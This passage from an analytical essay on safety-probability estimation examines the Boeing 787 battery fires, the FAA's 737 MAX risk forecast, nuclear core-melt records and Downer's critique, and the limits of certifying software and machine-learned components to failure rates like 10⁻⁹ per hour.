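Some standard inputs also have widely differing values. The FAA publishes a list of probabilities that manufacturers can use without further justification. For the chance that a flight will need its stall warning, which alerts pilots before the wings lose lift, the list gives 10⁻² per flight from service observations and 4×10⁻⁶ from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. If flights last two hours, the warning is broken on one flight in a million, and every flight that needs the warning but lacks it crashes, the first value gives 5×10⁻⁹ crashes per flight-hour, five times the limit. The second gives 2×10⁻¹², which is 1/500 of the limit.

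Aviation can tolerate a simpler calculation partly because approval depends less on the result. A design that meets the 10⁻⁹ limit must still survive any single failure and satisfy engineers who know how similar aircraft have behaved. The FAA has kept the values because it believes service experience shows that all these methods together achieve acceptable safety. That experience supports the methods as a whole but does not show that the calculated rates are accurate.

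Airlines also accumulate flight-hours much faster than utilities accumulate reactor-years, so they can test many of the inputs after an aircraft enters service, though they do not always do so. Vincent criticizes the lack of a systematic process for checking whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain valid throughout an aircraft's life, and says engineers may reopen the assessment only after an accident or incident. He wants them to update it continuously with in-service data.

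## When accidents contradicted the calculated rates

Two battery failures on the Boeing 787 tested one calculated rate about 16 months after Boeing delivered the first aircraft. Boeing had chosen lithium-ion batteries, which are light for the energy they store but can overheat and catch fire. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, after the passengers had left. Nine days later, a battery failed in an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed over Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. The FAA grounded the 787 the same day.

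During certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent (burst open and release its contents) about once in 10 million flight-hours. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that both failures had happened within the fleet's first 52,000 flight-hours.

### Two battery failures in 52,000 hours

If Boeing's estimate was right, the expected number of failures in 52,000 hours was 0.0052. The chance of two or more was

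$$1 - e^{-0.0052}(1 + 0.0052) \approx 1.35 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one failure per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate.

This calculation overstates the evidence a little. The count stops just after the second failure, and nobody would have done the calculation if the batteries had worked. Safety assessments for an airliner contain many such estimates, and a few may look wrong by chance. But if Boeing had made 1,000 estimates like this one, all correct, the chance that any would fail this badly would be only about 1.3 percent.

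The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) adds a third failure, at Narita airport near Tokyo in January 2014, and counts three in less than 250,000 flight-hours. The fleet was already flying with a redesigned battery when the third failure occurred. All three aircraft were based in Tokyo and failed in January. Investigators in both countries suspected that cold weather had contributed but could not establish it. If it did, the failure rate per flight-hour depended on where an aircraft spent winter nights, which a single rate for the whole fleet would not have shown.

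### An estimate based on no failures

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, had no service record for the new cells when it estimated their failure rate. It did have about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and nobody had reported a failure in any of them. A record of no failures gives an observed rate of zero, which is obviously too low. The company therefore used the Poisson model with a confidence level of 60 percent, which means finding the rate at which a clean record would have had a 40 percent chance. If the industrial cells had run for T hours in total, that rate is

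$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{0.92}{T}$$

At the more cautious 95 percent confidence level, the rate would have been 3/T, or 3.3 times higher. The chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would then have been about 1 in 7,000, so the choice of level explains very little of the gap.

The NTSB considered this way of estimating a failure rate normal for the industry, but it objected to the assumption that cells in an aircraft would fail as rarely as cells in industrial equipment. GS Yuasa believed the failure rate depended mostly on a cell's mechanical design and manufacture, which were similar for both kinds of cell, and less on its chemistry, which differed slightly. But the investigators found no documented comparison of how the two kinds would be used. Only the aircraft cells, for instance, would go through repeated changes of altitude. Analysts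 who pool data from different reactors also find it hard to decide which ones are alike.

The investigators also found that GS Yuasa's production process could leave wrinkles and stray particles inside a cell, and that its inspections could miss them. Such defects can cause a short circuit, but the Boston fire destroyed too much evidence for the NTSB to determine what caused the short circuit there.

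The 787's own battery had failed twice during development. One caught fire in November 2006 while a supplier was working on the charger, and another vented in a laboratory in July 2009. The FAA knew about both. Boeing's suppliers changed the design each time, which gave them a reason not to count these as failures of the final version. Still, an estimate that started from zero failures relied on a different battery's record and omitted these two failures.

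### The fire that was not in the fault tree

Boeing had also misjudged what a failed cell could do. It classified venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, so it designed the overcharge protections to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent.

The main evidence for this assumption was a single test in 2006, in which engineers drove a nail into one cell of a battery. The neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. But the engineers had not electrically grounded the battery, although it would be grounded in the aircraft, and had not heated it to its maximum operating temperature of 70°C. After the two failures, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. The overheating spread in both grounded batteries, one at 70°C and one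 at 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one, at 30°C. In an NTSB test at 70°C, it spread to every cell even without grounding.

The Boston battery failed without being overcharged, when one cell short-circuited internally and the failure spread. The calculation meant to show that fires would occur less than once in a billion flight hours did not include this sequence, so more accurate failure rates for the overcharging protections would not have helped. The NTSB criticised Boeing for not stating the assumption behind the calculation in its safety assessment. This omission made the assumption harder for reviewers at Boeing and the FAA to challenge.

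In April 2013 the FAA let the 787 fly again with better insulation between the battery cells and a steel enclosure that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The enclosure makes safety depend much less on the battery's failure rate, because the aircraft should survive even if the whole battery is destroyed. A year later, a joint FAA and Boeing team found that the 787 had "met its intended safety level". The aircraft as a whole may have done so, but the original battery did not meet the level intended for it.

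### Fifteen more crashes

Certification estimates come before an aircraft enters service. The FAA has a different method for defects that appear afterwards, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Its lifetime forecast multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{fleet risk} = N \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{fault}) \times \text{share of those exposed who die}$$

N is the number of times analysts expect the fault to occur over the fleet's remaining life. The result is roughly a number of fatal accidents, whereas a certification estimate is a rate per flight-hour.

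The FAA used this method after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A faulty sensor had indicated the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing it down. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued a directive to pilots on 7 November and completed its risk analysis on 3 December. The FAA forecast as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the software. The analysts assumed the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 to 45 years.

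If each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life, the fleet flies 288 million hours, and the forecast 15 crashes amount to 5×10⁻⁸ per flight-hour, about 50 times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If MCAS had just met the limit, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.3.

The same defect can look tolerable or intolerable depending on the period considered. The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction ready by July 2019. If about 400 aircraft each flew at a rate of 3,000 hours a year, they would fly some 700,000 hours in the seven months until then. At the forecast's average rate, the chance of another crash before the correction would be under 4 percent. Under TARAM, the lifetime forecast helps the FAA decide whether a defect needs correcting, and separate forecasts for the next 90 days and for the repair period help it decide how quickly.

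The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and grounded the fleet only after a second crash, on 10 March 2019, when MCAS again pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The two crashes killed 346 people. With about 350 aircraft in service, the forecast's assumptions implied a 1.5 percent chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March. One crash cannot establish a rate, but this one suggests that the forecast of 15 may have been far too low.

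A likely reason is the estimate of how pilots would respond. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA concluded 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. If the analysts simply multiplied by the one crew in 100 that would fail, a failure rate of one in ten would have raised the projection from 15 crashes to 150. The House Transportation Committee's investigation of the crashes found that Boeing had internal data on a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he did not know about these data.

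Bahrami was also unfamiliar with the details of the forecast. He defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying by saying that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them. The committee never learned which senior officials had seen the analysis. Engineers had presented it to a review board in Seattle, but in February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues still described the first crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

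Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, presented the forecast as evidence that the FAA should have grounded the aircraft. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, defended the original decision at a hearing because the agency had believed its directive to pilots was enough for the time being. An FAA spokesman added that such forecasts tend to overstate the risk. The forecast of 15 accidents does not settle the argument, since it assumed the aircraft would fly uncorrected for 30 years, which nobody proposed. But the small risk over seven months depended on an untested guess about pilots, and the FAA's handbook for the method gave no guidance on uncertain inputs. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an outside review commissioned by Congress, reported that FAA managers had declined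 to discuss the 737 MAX analysis, so the reviewers could not judge it.

Someone has to act when the evidence shows that a failure target is not being met. The FAA's method set no numerical threshold for grounding an aircraft and left the decision to the administrator. This allowed for judgement, but it also meant that a forecast 50 times worse than the certification limit had no automatic effect.

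### How often reactors have melted

The few large reactor accidents are well known, but people disagree about what to count. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had three major accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so five have melted down in all.

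| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 4×10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻⁴ |
| Melted reactors | 5 | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ |

The lower end of each interval is the rate that would give a 5 percent chance of at least as many events as occurred, and the upper end is the rate that would give a 5 percent chance of no more than that number. Both intervals are calculated as if the events were independent, but one tsunami caused three of the five melts, so the second interval is too narrow.

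The count of five melted cores is the better numerator for comparison with a core damage frequency, because that frequency is a rate per reactor and expected numbers of melts add up across reactors even when the reactors fail together. The count of three accidents is more useful for judging how much evidence there is. Including smaller accidents in early reactors, such as the partial melt at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise both counts. Such choices largely explain why the worldwide estimates that the NRC's staff collected differ by a factor of twenty.

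Calculated rates today are often much lower. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japanese utilities calculate core damage frequencies of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for their operating reactors. The next table gives the chance of at least three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years at different rates, assuming every reactor in history had the same rate.

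| Rate per reactor-year | Where the rate comes from | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Low end of current Japanese calculations | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | High end of current Japanese calculations | 0.2 | 1 in 870 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | The 1975 Reactor Safety Study | 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | The usual target | 2 | 32% |

The record therefore fits the usual target fairly well. It fits the Reactor Safety Study's estimate poorly, though not badly enough to rule it out, and it is very hard to reconcile with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year over the whole history of nuclear power. Raju reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 analysis of the accident record.

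### Which accidents still count

Defenders of the calculations reply that nobody claimed a rate of 10⁻⁵ for every reactor in history. They argue that the accident record should not be applied to a present-day plant because the reactors that melted down were different from it, engineers have since corrected the faults, and some studies did not cover the kind of hazard that struck Fukushima.

The first reason is clearly right about Chernobyl, whose Soviet design had no close Western equivalent. But excluding Chernobyl also means excluding the operating years of similar reactors, which total fewer than 1,000. That leaves two accidents in about 19,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of two or more is still only 1.6 percent. If Fukushima is also excluded, only Three Mile Island remains, and the chance of at least one accident is 17 percent. The statistical case against a rate of 10⁻⁵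 therefore depends mainly on whether Fukushima counts.

Fukushima is harder to dismiss. Its reactors were an old American design, but many accounts concentrated on weaknesses that were not specific to that design, such as poor protection against tsunamis. Zheng and colleagues note that there were opportunities to build tsunami defences in 2008, but the work was postponed. They blame a degraded safety culture and a "safety myth", the belief that a plant that follows the rules is completely safe. A neighbouring country with better management could reasonably say that its plants are safer, but it would need evidence about its management, and core damage calculations contain little of that.

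The second reason, that engineers have corrected the faults, is plausible for particular faults. Operators did learn from Three Mile Island, and plants in several countries have added equipment since Fukushima. But reactors have not yet run long enough since Fukushima to tell how much this has helped. They have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years without another core melt, and the chance of this would be about 41 percent even if the rate were still 1.5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. For the chance to fall below 5 percent, they would have to run for some 20,000 reactor-years without a core melt, which would take the world's 440 or so reactors about 45 years.

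If reactors before 2011 were too different from today's for their accidents to count, their years without accidents should not count either. That leaves no core melts in 6,000 reactor-years, which is compatible at the 95 percent level with any rate up to 5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, five times the usual target. This record is too short to support a rate of 10⁻⁵, so that support has to come from the calculation itself.

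As for the third reason, a study that covers only failures inside the plant does not estimate how often tsunamis will destroy it, so a tsunami is not evidence against the study. But its result is only part of the core damage frequency, and comparing that part with a target for the total makes the plant look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Japanese utilities now calculate the risk from particular external hazards, and Zheng and colleagues report results between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year. The lowest means one core damage accident in ten billion years of operating a reactor, more than twice the age of the Earth. No geological record could establish such a figure directly, so it must depend on the model's assumptions about how earthquakes and tsunamis behave and how well the plant would withstand them.

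Zheng and colleagues, several of whom work or have worked for Japan's atomic energy agency, warn of a "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which utilities adjust their calculations, perhaps without realising it, to meet a strict target. They add that Japan's regulator mostly comments on the utilities' calculations and does not rigorously verify them. They think a target of 10⁻⁴ would do little good either, because the utilities' calculated rates already meet it and they would have no reason to improve. They propose that each utility set a target below its plant's current calculated rate and make physical improvements to reach it. That gives utilities a reason to keep improving, but if the current rate is calculated as ten times too low, the new target will be based on the same error.

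### Downer's argument

In *Disowning Fukushima*, the sociologist John Downer (2013) asks why policymakers' long-standing belief that experts could calculate the probability of a nuclear catastrophe survived Fukushima, as it had survived earlier accidents. He argues that public accounts of the disaster let risk assessors "disown" it. When people say that the reactor was unusual, or that its faults have since been corrected, they blame one plant and not the method of assessment. Downer is more interested in the combined effect of these accounts than in whether each is correct. He grants that they are persuasive but does not find them entirely credible.

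He warns of a method that no accident could discredit. Every accident has particular causes, so somebody can always find a difference between the plant that failed and the plants still running. Engineers then correct that fault, and the calculated rate for the remaining plants stays low or falls. After three such accidents, the method's reputation is as good as before, although each accident came as a surprise.

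Downer goes further in extracts published by The Ecologist as *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014). He argues that there are credible reasons to think that nobody can calculate the reliability a reactor needs, and that reactors are much less reliable than the official figures. These claims are separate, because accidents can show that past calculated accident rates were too low without showing that the calculation is impossible. The WASH-1400 team's correct ranking of small leaks and operator error before Three Mile Island suggests that the method can find real weaknesses even when its total is unreliable.

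He also writes, in a passage quoted by A4NR's *Dr. John Downer write on the fallacy of probabilistic risk assessment*, that people accept that airliners occasionally crash, whereas nobody expects any nuclear plant to melt down. That fairly describes public expectations, but the regulators' own numbers never justified them. With 440 reactors, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year means a core melt somewhere in the world about every 23 years. Commissioner Bernthal had wanted the NRC to state its goal in this form.

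### Testing the plant and testing the method

The best answer to Downer is that an accident can be poor evidence about the plants still running. If a plant has moved its emergency generators to high ground, the flooding of generators elsewhere becomes weaker evidence about its future. Refusing to make any such adjustment would be a mistake, because repairs could then never lower a plant's estimated risk. A response to an accident can also be tested if it identifies a specific fault. Inspectors can check whether other plants have the same fault and whether the correction works, and analysts can add the missing accident sequence to every model and see whether the calculated rates rise.

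This answer works for the risk of a present-day plant, but it does not improve the method's track record, because owners and regulators considered the plants whose cores melted safe enough at the time. Judging the method requires comparing each estimate with what happened afterwards to the plants it covered, regardless of later repairs. Similarly, the 787's redesigned battery may be very safe, but Boeing's original estimate was wrong by a factor of several hundred, which is a reason to be more cautious about the next estimate that relies on records from a different kind of equipment.

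Comparing accidents with calculated rates is difficult for reactors because many plants had no complete calculation before their accidents. According to Zheng and colleagues, Japan had been reluctant to make risk assessment part of its mandatory rules, and relied on assumptions that did not account for severe external hazards. An advocate of risk assessment can therefore argue that Fukushima shows the danger of not using it. This is partly convincing, since a good study of tsunamis might have prompted the owner to build defences. But such a study would have faced the same lack of evidence about rare, extreme events that led Livermore and EPRI to disagree about earthquakes at Surry.

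Regulators should therefore keep a plant's calculated rate, which is revised after each repair, separate from a measure of how far earlier calculated rates, as originally published, have differed from experience. A regulator who knows that such estimates have often been too low can demand a larger margin from the next plant, even if reviewers find no fault in its model.

### Why aircraft are easier to check

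*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that experts can know how reliable jetliners are but not how reliable reactors are. Jetliners do accumulate far more operating experience. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours in ten years. If none failed, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 100 reactors would need to run for 300 years without a core melt to show with the same confidence that its melt rate was below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

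The 787's batteries show the limit of this advantage. Decades of airline flying had provided no experience of large lithium-ion batteries, so when the 787 entered service, its engineers had about as little relevant experience to draw on as the designers of a new reactor. The error in the estimated failure rate became apparent within 52,000 flight-hours because the error was so large. If the true rate had been ten times the estimate, or one failure per million hours, the error would probably have gone unnoticed for years, since the chance of any failure in the first 52,000 hours would have been only 5 percent. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly for 1,000 years without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for a single catastrophic failure condition at 95 percent confidence.

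## Why software errors were left out of the failure rates

Boeing's estimate of how often the 787's battery cells would fail was badly wrong, but engineers can measure that rate by counting failures in a large group of cells. They cannot do the same for software errors, because software does not wear out or break, and every copy of a program has the same errors throughout its service. Aviation regulators therefore left software out of the calculated rates and relied on rules about how companies develop it.

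### The same error in every copy

Two pumps of the same type usually fail at different times because they differ slightly in manufacture and use, so a second pump is worth having. Two copies of a program have no such differences, so they give the same output if they start in the same state and receive the same inputs. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter goes up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, which makes the program fail. If three computers start this program together, all three will work 65,535 times and then fail on the same run, and a fourth would fail with them.

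It is not obvious what a "failure rate" means for such a program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs vary unpredictably. Suppose each input has a probability p of triggering an error, and the program receives K inputs per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then approximately

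$$1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

which is the Poisson formula with a rate of Kp. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second receives 36,000 inputs an hour. To fail less than once in a billion hours, it must give a wrong answer to no more than one input in 36 trillion.

The rate at which a software error causes failures depends on where and how people use the program. If an error appears only on landing at an airport below sea level, an airline that never visits such an airport has a failure rate of zero from that error, while an airline based at one encounters it every day.

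Daniels and Tudor object that the formula assumes a constant probability of failure, which most software does not have. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. A whole fleet would fail that same day, so adding up the hours of many aircraft would not have helped. This is a good argument against trusting a rate when the test leaves out a condition that matters, but a rate can still be meaningful for errors that depend on a varied stream of inputs, such as gusts and sensor readings.

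### Levels set by severity

In its 2024 circular, the FAA defines an error as a mistake, for example in a system's requirements or design, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. The agency accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors. This work becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe.

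The usual standard for aviation software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts it as one way to comply. The standard assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. The table combines the numbers of objectives listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* with the FAA's limits for failure conditions of the same severity.

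| Software level | Worst effect | Objectives to satisfy | Limit for the failure condition, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | About 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | About 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | 62 | About 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | 26 | About 10⁻³, for reference only |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives. The objectives at the other levels cover plans, reviews, tests and records. For instance, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and people outside the development team must check some of the work. At Level A, tests derived from the requirements must also exercise the program's branches very thoroughly.

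The software level and the failure limit appear in the same row only because both follow from severity. DO-178C says, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so the row does not show that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The limit for Level A is 100 times stricter than the limit for Level B, but nobody has shown that Level A's two additional objectives and more independent checking make dangerous errors 100 times rarer.

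### A calculation without a software term

In the earlier example of two computers whose hardware fails independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour each, the chance of losing both on a one-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. This calculation includes no failure rate for software. The software goes through the Level A process, and the manufacturer submits the evidence for that separately.

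Now suppose both computers run the same program, and an error in it disables them both once in 10 million hours. The true rate of losing both is then about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the calculated rate of 10⁻¹⁰. The calculation gives the same result however good or bad the program is, so in effect it treats the program as perfect.

The FAA states that it provides probability values only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. But its definition of a failure condition covers errors as well as failures, and the law requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable. The calculated rate therefore supports only part of the finding the law requires. For software errors, the FAA relies on the quality of the development work and on a design that contains the effects of a malfunction.

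### Different programs for the same job

If identical copies fail together, one remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the computers vote. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three programs each run once a second and fail on one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion, which gives a system failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

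In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of a program written to the same requirements and ran each on a million inputs. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, a hypothesis the researchers rejected at the 99 percent confidence level. If three versions had failed independently at the average rate, voting would have cut failures by a factor of nearly 500. Hatton (1997) estimated from the same data that the real improvement was a factor of five to nine.

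Separate teams also cannot correct a mistake in the requirements they all receive. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that such mistakes cause essentially all failures of flight software and that programming errors cause none. MCAS on the 737 MAX fits this pattern, since the software did what Boeing designed it to do.

According to Daniels and Tudor, one of whom was at the meeting, EASA said that it would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all the flight controls. EASA promotes dissimilar software as a further protection but does not require it. The FAA took a different view of how much to demand, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to reconcile their positions. An improvement by a factor of five to nine is worth having in a flight-control system, but it is far too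 small to bring a failure rate that tests can establish down to 10⁻⁹.

### 4.6 billion hours

Testing the finished program looks like the most direct way to obtain a failure rate. The calculation is the one GS Yuasa used for its battery cells, but with 99 percent confidence instead of 60:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda}$$

For a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the failure-free test time T is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. The same figure appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,500 years to accumulate those hours, and would carry passengers throughout the test. If the software fails or the developers change it, the count generally starts again.

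Butler and Finelli considered several ways to shorten the test and rejected them all for flight controls. Running tests faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that fails at the required rate should first fail after about 1.3 years of testing. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's processing capacity, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

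Another approach is to correct each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its developers had removed one error, and on 0.08 percent after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend far beyond the data, to a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. They found that, if the trend held, the developers would have to remove 23 errors, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

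Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, likewise concluded that nobody could confirm such extreme reliability numerically. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and the software then runs for T hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another T hours without failing is

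$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-2\lambda T}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \frac{1}{2}$$

So after a program has run for 10,000 hours without failure, the assessor should give only even odds that it will run for another 10,000 without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Some programs may well have failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour, but testing cannot identify them.

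### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor normally knows more than the test record, including how carefully the developers worked. Rushby explains an idea from Littlewood and others for using this knowledge. It treats good development work as evidence that a program is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program cannot fail, so

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

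According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and want tests to show that it fails less than about once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on a low probability that the software is imperfect. To reach 10⁻⁹ this way, only one in a billion programs that pass the Level A process could be imperfect.

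Rushby doubts that the Level A process achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Several incidents before 2011 involved software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours, and he suggests that the overall failure rate may be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If testing of complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, the Level A process gives a probability of imperfection of about one in 10,000. These are rough guesses, but they show how aircraft software can have a good safety record even if the process falls far short of 10⁻⁹.

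Conservative Bayesian methods combine a judgement of this kind with operating experience. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor can defend a probability q that the software is perfect. The method then gives the remaining probability to whichever failure rate makes the final answer worst. After T hours without a failure, the mean failure rate is at most

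$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{1}{eT}$$

where e is about 2.72. If q is 90 percent, the mean falls to 10⁻⁹ after about 41 million hours, which the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly in 14 years. That is about a hundredth of the 4.6 billion hours.

Most of this saving disappears if the regulator asks for confidence instead of a mean. The worst case is then an imperfect program that fails only slightly more often than 10⁻⁹ per hour, because 41 million failure-free hours are almost no evidence against such a rate. Those hours raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ only from 90 to 90.4 percent, and reaching 99 percent would take 2.4 billion hours. As with reactors, the choice between a mean and a percentile can determine whether a system passes.

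The result also depends heavily on q. If the assessor can defend a q of only 50 percent, the formula requires about 370 million hours, nine times as many. There is little evidence for choosing between these values. Rushby points out that companies do not publish their internal data on errors, so researchers cannot compare the levels with what happened in service. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C. They found it hard to identify the reasons connecting its evidence to its conclusions. The standard may work well, but experienced companies and close supervision may deserve part of the credit.

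The idea of perfection is more useful for small programs. Rushby recommends a simple monitor that checks whether the main system meets its safety requirements and, if it doesn't, signals other systems to ignore it. Suppose the main system malfunctions dangerously once in a million hours, and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The two numbers can be multiplied to give 10⁻⁹ per hour, because whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which inputs make the main system fail. One in 1,000 is believable because engineers can check a short program far more thoroughly than a long one. However, the monitor can also raise false alarms and shut off a system that the pilots need.

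### Reactors that must survive the error

A digital protection system in a reactor often runs the same software in several redundant channels, and one error could disable them all. Rasmussen's team had found this kind of failure, called a common-cause failure, the most uncertain in 1975. Under a 1993 policy, the NRC has applicants assume that such a failure occurs together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure would disable a function the plant needs, they must provide a different way to perform it. In 2023 the Commission also allowed them to use risk assessment to justify other solutions.

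The basic test is whether the plant can survive the software error, so it requires no probability for that error. The FAA similarly checks whether an aircraft can survive the failure of any single part. Lawrence (1993), in *Software Reliability and Safety in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems*, a report for the NRC, argued that nobody can fully understand software apart from its hardware and its application.

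Nuclear analysts can also include software in a calculated failure rate more easily than aviation engineers, because a protection system acts only when something has gone wrong. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, the digital system fails once in 1,000 demands, and a different kind of backup fails once in 100 demands. If the two fail independently, the reactor fails to shut down at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per year. Testers can support the software figure by running about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. In slides titled *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby considers such testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

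The simulated demands must resemble real emergencies, including some that no reactor has experienced, so the result depends on the quality of the engineers' list of accidents. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says in its guidance that it is widely accepted that a safety assessment cannot rest on checking and testing the finished software alone. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (2024) developed a method that places software failures in a fault tree and estimates their probabilities, including those of common-cause failures. A research report for ONR found that space was the only other high-risk industry with a comparably advanced probabilistic approach to digital controls.

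### Components that learn from data

Machine learning makes aviation's approach harder to apply. Developers train a neural network on examples, such as pictures of runways, and nobody writes down a requirement for each thing it learns. DO-178C calls for tracing software's behaviour from requirements to individual lines of code, so a reviewer cannot follow it for a neural network.

The FAA's 2024 circular has no separate rule for machine-learned components. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its approach, which it calls learning assurance, extends development assurance to collecting data and to training and testing the model. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for developing machine-learned components.

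In guidance from 2024, EASA also asked developers for bounds on how much worse a model might perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Such a bound is closer to a failure probability than anything in DO-178C, but it applies to errors per input, and only if the inputs in service resemble the development data.

If a neural network correctly classifies a million independent test images, its developers can be 95 percent confident that it errs on fewer than three images in a million. At ten images a second, that allows about one error every nine hours, which is far above the limit for catastrophic failures. Many of these errors would be harmless, since one misclassified image among hundreds of correctly classified ones need not affect the aircraft. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the engineers would still need other equipment to catch the network's errors, and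 evidence that fog or glare on the runway would not make both fail.

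## What a certified probability of AI harm would have to state

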